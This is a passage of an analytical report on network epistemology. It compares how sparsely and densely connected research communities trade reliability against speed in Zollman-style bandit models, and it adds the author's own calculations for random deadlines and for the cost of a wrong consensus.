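# Speed versus reliability in sparsely connected research communities that face a deadline

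## How research communities and deadlines are modelled

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of contacts in a group affects what its members come to believe. It draws on philosophy, economics, computer science and several other fields, and it relies heavily on mathematical models and simulations because researchers can't experimentally change the contacts within a whole discipline. Some models represent scientists who choose between rival methods and learn from one another's results. In some of these, a community whose members see few of each other's results ends up with the better method more often than one in which everyone sees every result, but it takes much longer. The delay may matter a great deal if the work has to finish by some date, or if an early answer is worth more than a late one. Research on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people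 intend) may be in that position, if forecasts of rapid progress in AI are right.

The basic model comes from economics. In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal studied people who choose between options of unknown worth, such as farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop, and who can draw on their own experience and that of the people around them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), and a good deal of later philosophy of science builds on his version.

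### A known method and a new one

The researchers in the model face a two-armed bandit, which is like a slot machine with two levers, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. In the simplest example in the working version of Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), one lever is a known method that succeeds half the time. The other is a new method that succeeds either somewhat more or somewhat less than half the time, say 60% or 40%, and nobody knows which. In every round, each researcher chooses a method to use, sees her own result and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and revises her beliefs.

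A researcher's belief is a single number, the probability that the new method is better. She revises it by Bayes's rule, multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the results are if the new method is better than if it is worse. With the 60% and 40% success rates above, a success with the new method multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a failure divides them by 1.5.

The known method succeeds half the time whether the new one is good or bad, so its results do not change this number. Only people who try the new method produce evidence about it.

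In this model, each researcher uses the method that currently looks better and never tries the other just to learn about it. Economists call this myopic choice. Bala and Goyal explain that they assumed it because the mathematics would otherwise become very hard. Fully rational researchers would have an incentive to experiment strategically, and would have to work out what their neighbours' choices revealed about results they could not see themselves. The researchers in the model instead take their neighbours' results at face value and infer nothing from the choices behind them.

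Zollman's opening example shows how researchers can abandon the better treatment. Four medical researchers assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being the better one, so the last two try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results, of a kind that has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four see both results, and their beliefs drop to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone is now below one half, so nobody uses the new treatment in the next round. Two such results have a probability of 0.16 when the treatment is better, so this outcome is not extremely unlikely. Had the most optimistic researcher seen only her own result, her belief would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

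In the model, once every researcher has gone back to the known method, no more evidence about the new one arrives, so their beliefs and choices stop changing. Researchers who wrongly favour the new method keep using it, and its poor results eventually change their minds. The only lasting mistake the community can make is therefore to give up a good new method too early.

Later papers often change the set-up slightly. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018) describes a version in which the researchers are unsure of both methods. One succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with slightly more, and each researcher keeps a separate running estimate for each. A community can still get trapped using the worse method, though the trap is less absolute. If early bad luck lowers the estimate of the better method, results from the worse one don't correct it, and the community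 can settle permanently on the worse method once its estimate of that method stabilises at a higher value.

*Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman's survey of the field, describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the person who tries a possibly inferior option risks a worse result while the whole group gains from the information. Myopic researchers provide this good only unintentionally, for as long as some of them believe the new method is better and others don't.

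### Who sees whose results

In these models, a research community is a network in which a link joins two researchers who see each other's results. Density is the share of possible links that exist, and it is low in a sparse network and high in a dense one.

The cycle, the wheel and the complete network come up repeatedly. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each is linked to two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with an extra researcher at the hub, who is linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. Ten researchers have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible links. The cycle uses 10 of them, for a density of 0.22, and the wheel uses 18 (nine around the rim and nine spokes), for a density of 0.40. The complete network uses all 45 (own arithmetic). Zollman describes the wheel more loosely, in words that would also fit a ring of ten in which one member is linked to all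 the others, which has 17 links. Density also depends on size. In a cycle of 100 researchers, each still has two neighbours, but the density is only 0.02.

Each result reaches only the researchers directly linked to the one who produced it. In a ring of ten, three people see each result, including its producer, while in a complete network all ten do. Good news about a method spreads around the ring only as each researcher in turn adopts the method and produces results for the next one to see. Bad news spreads just as slowly, which protects the ring.

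Bala and Goyal showed the danger of extra links with an extreme case. In an endless line of people, each person sees the neighbour on either side. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of the new method, which is better than the old one. Links are then added so that everyone also sees the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. If all five fail in the first round, everybody has seen five failures, against at most three successes among themselves and their two neighbours. This is enough to overturn their mild optimism, and the entire line drops the new method for good. With a success rate of 60%, the probability of five failures is about 1% (own arithmetic), however many people the line contains.

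Without the five, the line settles on the better method with certainty. People whose neighbourhoods do not overlap get independent evidence, so each has a separate chance of a run of results good enough to keep her using the better method. With enough such people, somebody almost surely persists. Bala and Goyal also proved that in a connected community (one where a chain of links leads from anybody to anybody else) all members get the same payoff in the long run, so if one person persists with the better method, the others eventually adopt it too. The argument requires enough separation that one unlucky streak cannot stop everyone, and enough connection that a success can spread.

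Any real community is finite, so there is always some chance that everyone in it has bad luck at once. In Bala and Goyal's simulations of a ring, that chance fell quickly as the ring grew. Zollman simulated small networks of different shapes and found that the sparser ones were more reliable but slower.

### Four measures of success

A community converges when all its researchers have settled on the same method. Reliability here means only the probability that it converges on the better method, with no time limit. A community that eventually converges on the better method can still be wrong or undecided for most of its life. At least three other measures are reasonable: the probability of having converged on the better method by some round T, the average payoff over all rounds, and the quality of the best solution anyone in the community holds.

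Different measures of performance can disagree about which of two networks is better. Suppose a dense network always converges at round 10 and picks the better method with probability 0.8, while a sparse one always converges at round 100 and picks the better method with probability 0.9. Until convergence, half the researchers use each method. Each use of the better method has a payoff of 1, and each use of the worse has a payoff of 0. The numbers are invented, and the results are this report's own arithmetic.

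| Measure | Dense | Sparse | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the end | 0.80 | 0.90 | Sparse |
| Right by round 50 | 0.80 | 0 | Dense |
| Average payoff over 200 rounds | 0.785 | 0.70 | Dense |
| Someone uses the better method at round 50 | 0.80 | 1 | Sparse |

By round 200 the sparse network has long since converged and is more likely to be right, but its average payoff is still lower because half its members spent 100 rounds on the worse method. It catches up at round 370, and over 1,000 rounds it leads 0.86 to about 0.80.

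Bandit theory has long distinguished between the final choice and the running total. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients who need the cure, so every use of a worse treatment counts. A company testing face creams cares only about which cream it finally sells. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict when there are three or more options. The tighter the guarantee a strategy gives on losses along the way, the higher the lower bound on its expected loss from the final choice. To keep losses low along the way, a strategy must try inferior options very rarely. Trying every option equally often loses more along the way, but in the long run it reduces the error in the final choice much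 faster.

This theorem holds in the long run, but the same paper shows that over a small or moderate number of rounds, strategies built to keep the running total high can also make the better final choice. The theorem is about a single decision-maker and does not cover the two-option case, so it applies to research communities only by analogy. Still, the two results suggest that which of two ways of exploring is better may depend on the time available, even when only the final answer counts.

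The best solution that anyone holds matters little in a two-armed bandit, where there are only two methods. It matters more when researchers search among hundreds of possible designs, some of which are hard to reach by small improvements. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) point out in *Group problem solving* that fewer links may preserve diverse approaches but also hinder the spread of good solutions. One group may then hold an excellent design while the average researcher still works with a poor one. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the people who need the design can find it.

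### Deadlines and discounting

A hard deadline is a known last round. If only the final answer matters, and a wrong answer is worth no more than no answer, the better network is the one more likely to be right by that round. In the invented example, the dense network is better for deadlines from round 10 to round 99, and the sparse network is better from round 100 on.

Often nobody knows the last round. A random deadline is a fixed chance, call it $h$, that time runs out in any given round, whatever has happened before. The community gets through one round with probability $1-h$, through two with probability $(1-h)^2$, and through $T$ rounds with probability $(1-h)^T$. If success is worth $V$ and comes once the community has got through $T$ rounds, its expected value is

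$$V(1-h)^T.$$

Discounting treats a payoff as worth less the later it comes, even if it is certain to come. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies the payoff once for each round of delay, so success after $T$ rounds is worth $V\gamma^T$. If $\gamma = 1-h$, this equals the expected payoff when each round carries a chance $h$ of running out of time. A 1% chance per round therefore has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out the same equivalence for a stream of payoffs. The payoff due after $t$ rounds counts only if the process is still running, which has probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total up to a random end equals the discounted total with no end.

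A random deadline hurts slow networks much more than a hard deadline with the same average. With a hard deadline of 300 rounds, the invented sparse network is worth 0.9 and the dense one 0.8. With a random deadline and an expected 300 rounds left, which means $h = 1/300$, the sparse network is worth about 0.64 and the dense one about 0.77. A random deadline often arrives well before its average, and an early end hurts only the network that is still undecided. The break-even horizon, meaning the expected number of rounds left at which the two networks are worth the same, is about 765 rounds here, more than seven times as long as the sparse network takes to converge (all own arithmetic).

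In simulations the time to convergence varies from run to run, so the correct weight is the average of the formula's values over the runs, not its value at the average time. Suppose $h = 0.01$, and half the runs take 20 rounds while half take 180. The average weight over the runs is 0.49, but the formula gives 0.37 at the average time of 100 rounds (own arithmetic). The weights differ because, compared with a run of 100 rounds, the quick runs gain more weight than the slow ones lose. A calculation from average times alone therefore undervalues a network whose times vary widely.

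The constant $h$ is a strong assumption. More generally, the weight on success at round $T$ is the probability that time has not run out by then. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses this rule when the chance of running out of time changes over time. If this chance per round (the rate) is constant but unknown, the weights fall more slowly at long delays. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) works through a case in which higher rates are progressively less likely, which gives a weight of $1/(1+kT)$, where $k$ is the average rate. With an average of 1% per round, success at round 500 gets a weight of 0.17, against less than 0.01 if the rate is known to be 1% (own arithmetic). If time has not run out after 500 rounds, the rate was probably low all along, so uncertainty about the rate gives late success more weight and favours the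 slower network.

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a fixed discount factor may be inaccurate where the chance of stopping depends on what people do or on the state they have reached. If the researchers' own results can move the deadline in either direction, two networks working on the same problem may face different values of $h$.

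## Zollman's small communities: fewer links, better answers, longer waits

Zollman's four medical researchers abandon the better treatment because the two who are testing it each see both discouraging results. The table compares this with a case in which each researcher sees only her own result.

| Researcher | Starting belief | After her own result only | After both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1796 |
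| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2992 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.3163 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.4632 |

The last column is Zollman's, and the one before it is own arithmetic. A and B ran no trial of the new treatment, so without news from the others their beliefs stay put. For D, Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{0.66\times0.4}{0.66\times0.4+0.34\times0.6}=\frac{0.264}{0.468}\approx0.564.$$

Zollman prints 0.5621, which looks like a small slip. Nothing depends on it, since D is above one half either way.

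Zollman's probability of 0.16 for this bad luck covers only the first round, and the danger is greater over many rounds. Suppose every later trial of the new treatment is encouraging with probability 0.6 and discouraging with probability 0.4. Working alone, D gives up once her discouraging results outnumber the encouraging ones by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or about 0.44. If all four researchers see every result, the chance that they lose the treatment is also 0.44 (own arithmetic). Their beliefs rise and fall together, so D is always the most optimistic, and the group loses the treatment when she drops it. Having three colleagues therefore speeds up the evidence without making the group more likely to keep the treatment than D would be alone.

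C is less patient and, on her own, gives up as soon as she is one result behind, which happens with probability 0.67. If C and D never heard from each other, the probability that both give up would be 0.67 × 0.44, or about 0.30. At least one of them would stay with the better treatment 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the group that shares everything (own arithmetic), but A and B would never find out about it.

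### The simulations

Zollman's example has four hand-picked beliefs and one unlucky round. To test whether the pattern was general, he simulated cycles, wheels and complete networks of up to about eleven researchers, with 10,000 runs for each network. Each researcher started with a random belief between 0 and 1. The new method was always better, though the researchers didn't know that. Every run ended either in failure, when everybody was using the known method, or in success, when everybody's belief in the new one exceeded 0.9999.

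At every size he studied, the cycle was more reliable than the wheel, and both were more reliable than the complete network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Figure descriptions for Computational Philosophy*, the cycle's reliability rises from about 0.75 with four researchers to nearly 1 with eleven, and the complete network's rises from about 0.65 with three to nearly 0.9 with eleven. But the complete network was the quickest to succeed, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

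The reliability that a sparse network gains over a dense one is now called the Zollman effect. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) traces the name to Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, who used it for cases in which scientists improve their beliefs by failing to communicate.

A short calculation explains why the complete network does as badly as it does. Let $m$ be the starting belief of its most optimistic member. As in the example, the community abandons the new method when she does, which requires the evidence against the method to outweigh her starting odds of $m/(1-m)$. A standard result in probability, Ville's inequality, says that evidence will ever favour a false hypothesis over the true one by a factor of $k$ with probability at most $1/k$. So the chance of failure is at most $(1-m)/m$. If $n$ researchers draw their beliefs at random, the highest of them has density $nm^{n-1}$,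 and averaging over it gives a floor for the reliability $R_n$ of the complete network:

$$R_n\;\ge\;\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-m}{m}\right)nm^{n-1}\,dm\;=\;2\left(1-2^{-n}\right)-\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-2^{-(n-1)}\right).$$

The floor is 0.63 for three researchers and 0.90 for eleven, very close to the simulated curve (own arithmetic). So the complete network's reliability depends almost entirely on how hopeful its most hopeful member is at the start. A larger community does better mainly because it is more likely to include someone who starts out very hopeful.

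For a single researcher the same integral gives 0.31, and she can't do better than 0.5 because half the time she starts out below one half and never tries the new method (own arithmetic). Isolation is therefore much worse than full sharing.

As complete networks grew, their average time to success fell, while for wheels and cycles it rose. Zollman calls this relationship strange, but part of it is easy to explain. In a complete network, each new member gives everyone else more results to see per round. Members of a larger cycle still see only three, news has to pass through more people, and there are more people who might be the last to be convinced.

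The stopping rule also adds to the cycle's times. With success rates of 60% and 40%, a researcher who starts at one half needs 23 more successes than failures to get past 0.9999, which takes about 115 trials on average. If all ten members of a community already use the new method, that is about 12 rounds in a complete network and about 38 in a cycle (own arithmetic). The average time to success includes those rounds, even though everybody is already using the better method. *Ignorance in Social Networks* uses a threshold of 0.99, which needs only about half as much evidence. Anyone with a deadline probably cares more about when people adopt the better method than about when they become nearly certain of it. Zollman's averages overstate the time to adoption for every network, by more rounds for the sparse ones.

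### Every network of up to six researchers

Three networks are a small basis for generalising, as Zollman himself says, and they differ in more than their number of links. The wheel might do worse than the cycle because of the position of its hub, which resembles Bala and Goyal's Royal Family, rather than because of its extra links.

Zollman checked this by simulating every possible network of three to six researchers, again 10,000 times each. There are 112 ways to connect six people without leaving anyone out, counting networks as the same if they differ only in which researcher holds which position. Among the networks of six, density predicted reliability better than any other common measure of a network's shape, and inequality in the number of links had no correlation with reliability. The wheel apparently did worse than the cycle because it has more links, not because its hub has a privileged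 position. The complete network, which has no hub, did worse still.

The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a researcher's contacts are also linked to each other, was the only other measure that significantly improved the prediction. Less clustering went with higher reliability. If two of my contacts see each other's work, the same unlucky result can discourage both, and I then lose two sources of further evidence at once.

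In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the community in two. Such a network of six researchers has five links, the fewest that can connect them and one fewer than a cycle has. The five fastest networks were either complete or missing at most three links.

Other simulations broadly agree with Zollman's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* reports that Angere and Olsson reached essentially the same result in 2017 over a larger range of networks, using a simulation called Laputa. In Laputa, researchers also learn how far to trust one another, and evidence keeps arriving whatever they believe. Because they can't cut off the evidence by abandoning a method, the simulation supports Zollman's result but doesn't directly support his explanation of it. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports that networks of equal density but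 different shape differ in how long ignorance persists. The number of links is therefore a good first guess at how a community will perform, but the shape of the network also matters.

### How a sparse network survives bad luck

Zollman attributes the reliability of sparse networks to what he calls inertia. He compared what happened after disappointing results in runs of the complete network of six and the most reliable network of six.

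When users of the new method got worse results than they should have expected, about four times as many researchers changed method in the complete network. This is the direct effect of the links, through which everyone sees the bad results at once.

He also looked at rounds in which only one researcher was still using the new method. She was almost three times as likely to give it up by the next round, with nobody taking her place, in the complete network as in the sparse one. The number of links can't explain this directly, because her own result is the only new one in either network. The difference lies in what she believed before that result arrived. In the complete network she has already seen all the bad results that drove her colleagues away, so her belief that the new method is better is probably not far above one half, whereas in the sparse network she may have missed most of those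 results.

D's case illustrates the difference. She starts with a belief of 0.66, and one discouraging result lowers it to 0.564, which isn't enough to stop her. If the next result is also discouraging, she stops, and the probability of that is 0.4 even though the treatment is better.

These figures come from only 100 runs, and Zollman doesn't report how many of them got down to a single user, so the factors of four and three are rough estimates. The direction of the effect is easy to believe because it follows from how the model works.

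The protection lasts only while members disagree. Those who have not yet heard the discouraging results keep testing the new method, and if it really is better, their own results will tend to be good and the others will eventually return to it. Philosophers of science call this transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then ends. Missing links can produce it, and Zollman later showed that stubborn researchers, who start with very strong opinions, can too.

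Inertia also accounts for the waiting, because missing links hold back lucky results as well as unlucky ones.

Before Zollman, philosophers had mostly looked to incentives to keep scientists spread over several approaches. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens argued that rewarding whoever succeeds first can draw some scientists to a theory that few expect to be right, because they would face little competition for the reward. In that account, scientists help the community by working on theories they think are probably wrong. In Zollman's model, researchers all work on the option they believe is best, and they choose different options because they have seen different evidence.

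### What the simulations leave out

None of the runs has a time limit, so a slow success counts as much as a quick one. Zollman reports times only as averages over the runs that succeeded. The probability of being right by round $T$ is a network's reliability multiplied by the share of its successful runs that had finished by then, which can't be calculated from the average.

The average times allow a rough calculation for a random deadline. The break-even horizon is the expected number of rounds left at which the sparse and dense networks do equally well. If each network always took its average time, this horizon would be approximately the sparse network's extra waiting time divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its reliability to the dense network's. In Zollman's chart for communities of six, every network's reliability is between 0.80 and 0.90. In the case most favourable to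 the sparse network, its reliability is 0.90 and the dense network's is 0.80, so the break-even horizon is about 8.5 times the extra wait. If the sparse network took 300 rounds longer, it would be the better choice only if the community could expect to have more than about 2,550 rounds left (own arithmetic). The multiple may be somewhat lower if the sparse network's times vary a lot from run to run.

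The multiple grows quickly as the gain in reliability shrinks. For reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, it is about 44 (own arithmetic). This matters because, as Zollman notes, a small increase in reliability sometimes takes substantially more time.

Zollman's simulations also overstate the advantage of sparse networks because they leave out cases where the new method is worse. In those cases, the community would always end up with the known method, and its links would affect only how long that took. Zollman concludes that the trade-off is even stronger than his charts suggest. If new methods are better only half the time, a gain of ten percentage points in his simulations becomes five in practice, while the sparse network is slower whether the new method is better or worse.

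The model cannot establish how often the real share is a half or a tenth. But in a field where most new ideas fail, cutting links would mostly prolong work on bad ones.

### When the model applies, and Zollman's advice on speed

Zollman lists three assumptions that might worry a reader: researchers learn from how well their chosen method performs, there is a known method whose results provide no information about the new one, and the new method's success rate is one of a few possibilities that everybody knows in advance. He thinks the first is harmless and the other two are less so. He says a different model without them leads to similar conclusions, but he had no space to present it.

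He defends the set-up by comparing it to the philosopher Larry Laudan's view that scientists should choose the theory with the greatest expected power to solve problems. Scientists can estimate this power from an established theory's long record, but a new theory has no record, so they can only find out by working with it. Zollman suggests that the same may be true of experimental techniques and apparatus. The analogy is weaker where work on an old approach also reveals something about its rival, because a community could then correct a premature rejection without anyone returning to the rejected method.

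Zollman reports that changing the number of methods or the gap between their payoffs did not change how the cycle, wheel and complete network ranked on reliability or on speed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, later found that fewer links help only for some values of the model's parameters.

Zollman says that whether speed or reliability matters more depends on the circumstances. If a community must get the right result however long it takes, he would limit the flow of information but keep the network connected. If speed is important and a mistake is less serious, he would prefer more links. He also thinks a large enough community might be able to gain a lot of speed by giving up a little accuracy.

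Zollman also favours connected groups when the researchers' initial estimates are probably close to the truth. Suppose the most optimistic member of a complete network starts out 95% sure of a new method that is in fact better. Under the bound for that network, the chance that the community abandons the method is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5% (own arithmetic). Cutting links could then improve reliability by at most about five percentage points, and the community would still wait longer for its answer.

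Nearly two decades later, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman takes much the same position. He writes that many social arrangements that preserve diversity have serious drawbacks, including slower consensus, and that whether they are worthwhile depends on the problem. If one option is clearly better, individuals are likely to find that out on their own, so cutting links delays consensus with little benefit.

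## A hundred researchers: what the extra reliability costs in time

Zollman gave his simulated researchers a very hard problem. The known method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with easier problems and larger communities to see how much of the Zollman effect remained. They varied the new method's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the trials per researcher per round from 1 to 6,000, and the community size from 4 to 100. At each setting they ran at least 10,000 simulations, comparing the cycle with the complete network. They lacked the computing power to try every combination, but they report that the trends held in all the ones they tried.

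### Easier problems, smaller gains

With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each, the cycle's lead in reliability is less than two percentage points when the new method succeeds 51% of the time. At 52.5% or higher, the cycle has no lead.

The lead disappears as the better method's success rate rises, because unlucky results become rare and a sparse network has few of them to keep from spreading. If the method succeeds 50.1% of the time, a batch of 1,000 trials contains fewer than 500 successes, and so counts against the method, about 46% of the time. At a success rate of 51%, this happens in only 25% of batches, and at 52.5% in only 5% (own arithmetic).

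Smaller batches make the effect larger because a researcher reconsiders more often, and each time she might give up after a short unlucky run. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that she needs about the same total number of trials to make up her mind, whatever the batch size. In a cycle, where she sees three people's results, batches of 20 give her 60 trials a round and batches of 100 give her 300. If she needs 1,200 trials, she has them after 20 rounds with the small batches and after 4 with the large ones. (The paper gives 12 instead of 4, apparently by mistake.)

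Zollman claimed that the cycle beats the complete network at every setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, and they allow that the effect may persist on easier problems at a level too small to detect. It would have to be very small, because if none of 10,000 runs fails, the true failure rate is probably below 0.03% (own arithmetic).

They also compared the size of the effect with the two networks' average time to converge, which they used as a measure of difficulty. The effect tended to be larger on slower problems. This is bad for anyone with a deadline, because cutting links helps most on problems that already take a long time.

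### Larger communities

The effect also depends on the size of the community. In a draft from February 2016, Rosenstock and colleagues note that at some settings the effect grows until the community has about ten members and then shrinks. In a very small community, the two networks hardly differ. With four researchers, for example, each has two neighbours in a cycle and three in a complete network.

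Their most striking case is a community of 100 researchers working on Zollman's original hard problem. The complete network converged on the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

The limit on the complete network's failures, derived above for Zollman's simulations, explains why there was so little left to gain. For $n$ researchers it simplifies to

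$$\text{chance of failure}\;\le\;\frac{1-2^{-(n-1)}}{n-1},$$

which is just under $1/(n-1)$. A sparse network can therefore add at most about 11 percentage points with ten researchers, 5 with twenty, 2 with fifty and 1 with a hundred (own arithmetic). This holds however hard the problem is and however little data each researcher collects.

Rosenstock and colleagues explain the decline differently, saying that researchers in a large community get so much information from their colleagues that they are almost always right. But the limit for 100 researchers is a failure rate of 1.01%, and the simulated rate was 0.88%. The limit doesn't depend on how much data arrives in each round, so the data can explain only the small remaining difference. Most of the decline seems to come from the starting beliefs. If 100 people draw their beliefs at random between 0 and 1, the most hopeful of them is on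 average 99% sure of the new method before anyone has tested it (own arithmetic), so it takes a lot of contrary evidence to discourage her.

Real fields may not contain a firm believer in the right idea. If nobody starts out with a belief above 0.6, the limit on the chance of failure in any large community is about 0.4/0.6, or 67% (own arithmetic). A complete network could come close to that limit if the evidence arrived in small enough steps, and a sparse one might do much better. So the finding that large communities don't need to cut links assumes that they have at least one firm believer in the right idea. That seems reasonable for an idea with a long history of advocates, but less so for one that everybody considers unlikely.

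As in Zollman's smaller cycles, the researchers spend some of the 1,977 rounds becoming nearly certain of a method that they all already use. If all 100 used the new method from the start and began with a belief of one half, a member of the complete network would need about 12 rounds to pass the 0.9999 threshold, and a member of the cycle about 384 (own arithmetic). The run would then continue until the slowest researcher passed the threshold.

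### Adding a random deadline

Let $R_s$ and $R_d$ be the reliabilities of a sparse and a dense network, $T_s$ and $T_d$ their convergence times, and $h$ again the chance per round that time runs out. If a right answer in time is worth 1 and anything else 0, the sparse network is better when

$$R_s(1-h)^{T_s}>R_d(1-h)^{T_d}.$$

For small $h$, taking logarithms turns this into the earlier rule for the break-even horizon:

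$$\frac{1}{h}>\frac{T_s-T_d}{\ln(R_s/R_d)}.$$

The left side is the expected number of rounds left. For the community of 100, the right side is

$$\frac{1977-20}{\ln(1/0.9912)}\approx 221{,}000 \text{ rounds},$$

or about 112 times as long as the cycle itself takes to converge (own arithmetic). The table gives the value of each network for different expected numbers of rounds left, also by own arithmetic.

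| Expected rounds left | Complete network | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.897 | 0.000 |
| 2,000 | 0.981 | 0.372 |
| 20,000 | 0.990 | 0.906 |
| 221,000 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

If a round lasted a week, the complete network would need 20 weeks and the cycle 38 years. The cycle would be the better choice only for a community that expected to have more than 4,000 years. The length of a round is arbitrary, but the ratio of 112 doesn't depend on it.

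The trade-off is less extreme in small communities. The time axis of Zollman's chart for networks of six runs from 200 to 1,400 rounds. As a rough guide, if a dense network has a reliability of 0.80 after 200 rounds and a sparse one has 0.90 after 1,400, the break-even horizon is 1,200/ln(0.90/0.80), or about 10,000 rounds, which is about seven times the sparse network's own convergence time (own arithmetic). That is still a long time, but a complete network of six fails much more often than one of a hundred, so there is more to gain by waiting.

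These figures use average convergence times, although the times vary from run to run. With 100 researchers, the variation makes almost no difference at break-even. The chance of running out of time in any one round is then so small that the value of success falls almost in a straight line with delay, so late runs cancel out early ones. With six researchers, the break-even horizon would fall from about 10,200 rounds to about 9,400 if the sparse network's times followed an exponential distribution, which is very spread out (own arithmetic).

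Sampling error matters more. With 10,000 runs, the complete network's true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 0.70% to 1.06%, which puts the horizon between about 184,000 and 279,000 rounds (own arithmetic). If everyone in the cycle had adopted the better method by round 1,000, the horizon would be roughly half as long, but still about 113 times the extra wait.

If the new method is better only half the time, the complete network is right 99.56% of the time overall, and the horizon for the same extra wait doubles to about 444,000 rounds (my arithmetic).

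### When a wrong consensus is worse than none

The comparison so far treats a wrong consensus as no worse than having no consensus by the deadline. This favours the complete network, which fails only by settling on the wrong answer, whereas the cycle fails only by running out of time. Someone who fears a confident mistake more than a long dispute would count a wrong consensus as worse.

Suppose the community of 100 faces a hard deadline at which the complete network has already converged and the cycle is nowhere near it, such as round 200. If a right consensus gains 1, a wrong one loses $C$, and an unsettled field is worth 0, then the complete network has an expected value of $0.9912-0.0088C$ and the cycle has a value of 0. The complete network is therefore better unless a wrong consensus loses more than about 112.6 times what a right one gains ($0.9912/0.0088$, own arithmetic).

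The answer is very different for six researchers. With a reliability of 0.80, the complete network has an expected value of $0.80-0.20C$, so an unsettled field is preferable if a mistake does more than four times as much harm as success does good (own arithmetic). A small group working on a hard problem with serious consequences might reasonably prefer to reach its deadline undecided.

With a random deadline, the cost of a mistake shortens the break-even horizon considerably. These are the horizons for 100 researchers (own arithmetic).

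| Cost of a wrong consensus, if a right one gains 1 | Break-even horizon in rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 221,000 |
| 1 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 19,000 |
| 50 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 890 |

In the model, a field that wrongly returns to the known method loses only the improvement it could have had, so it is no worse off than before anyone thought of the new method. A large loss $C$ has to come from outside the model, for instance from people who act on the consensus in ways they can't undo.

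With a deadline, time may also run out while researchers are still using a bad new method, a mistake they would otherwise correct in the model. Researchers in a complete network drop the bad method sooner, which is a reason to keep the links.

Valuing an unsettled field at 0 probably underrates the cycle. Half the members of an average community start out using the new method, and by the deadline most members may be using it. Whether this is worth anything depends on who needs the answer. A regulator who must approve one treatment can't do much with a divided profession, but if doctors each prescribe what they think best, patients benefit as soon as their own doctor is right. Suppose the value of an unsettled field equals the share of its members who use the better method. If a wrong consensus carries a penalty of 10, the complete network is worth about 0.90, and an unsettled cycle would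 be better if more than 90% of its members used the better method at the deadline. If a wrong consensus carries no extra penalty, the share would have to be above 99% (own arithmetic).

A similar calculation works for total successes over time. If all 100 researchers use the better method, they get about 100 more successes per round, out of 100,000 trials, than they would with the known method. Once both networks have converged, the cycle's extra reliability adds 0.88 successes a round. If half its members use the known method while it converges, the cycle falls about 96,000 successes behind and needs another 109,000 rounds to catch up. If only a tenth do, it needs about 20,000 rounds (own arithmetic).

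For doctors choosing between two nearly equal treatments, a gain of 0.88 successes in 100,000 trials is not worth cutting any links. This point applies widely, because the Zollman effect appears mainly when the methods are nearly equal. But Zollman also lets the payoffs stand for experimental results that bear on which theory is true. In that case, a difference of 0.1 percentage points means that the evidence is weak, but the question may still be very important.

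### Can a field tell which case it is in?

The break-even horizon for 100 researchers is more than twenty times the one for six. Applying such numbers requires knowing the community's size, how much data each member collects, and how far apart the methods are. In the draft, Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a real community can't know all this in advance. The difference between the methods is what its members are trying to find out. They conclude there that "decreasing connectivity is a robustly poor recommendation".

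The published version is milder and treats the models as descriptions of something that might happen in real communities and so deserves further study. Rosenstock and colleagues say we should be somewhat less confident that the effect matters in practice, because it disappears at so many settings. But they note that two experiments with people found some evidence of a similar effect. They also find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it, when researchers could instead require more data before dropping a method.

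Changing the structure of the model also changes the result. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* modifies how a later model of Zollman's represents the success of rival theories, the contact between scientists and the way they choose what to work on. It finds that whether connections make the community more or less efficient, and by how much, depends heavily on context.

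I put more weight on the delay than on the gain in reliability. The gain depends on the difficulty of the problem and on the starting beliefs, and it often vanishes. In Rosenstock and colleagues' comparison of speeds, the delay appeared at every community size and was longer in larger communities.

### Policy makers and a propagandist

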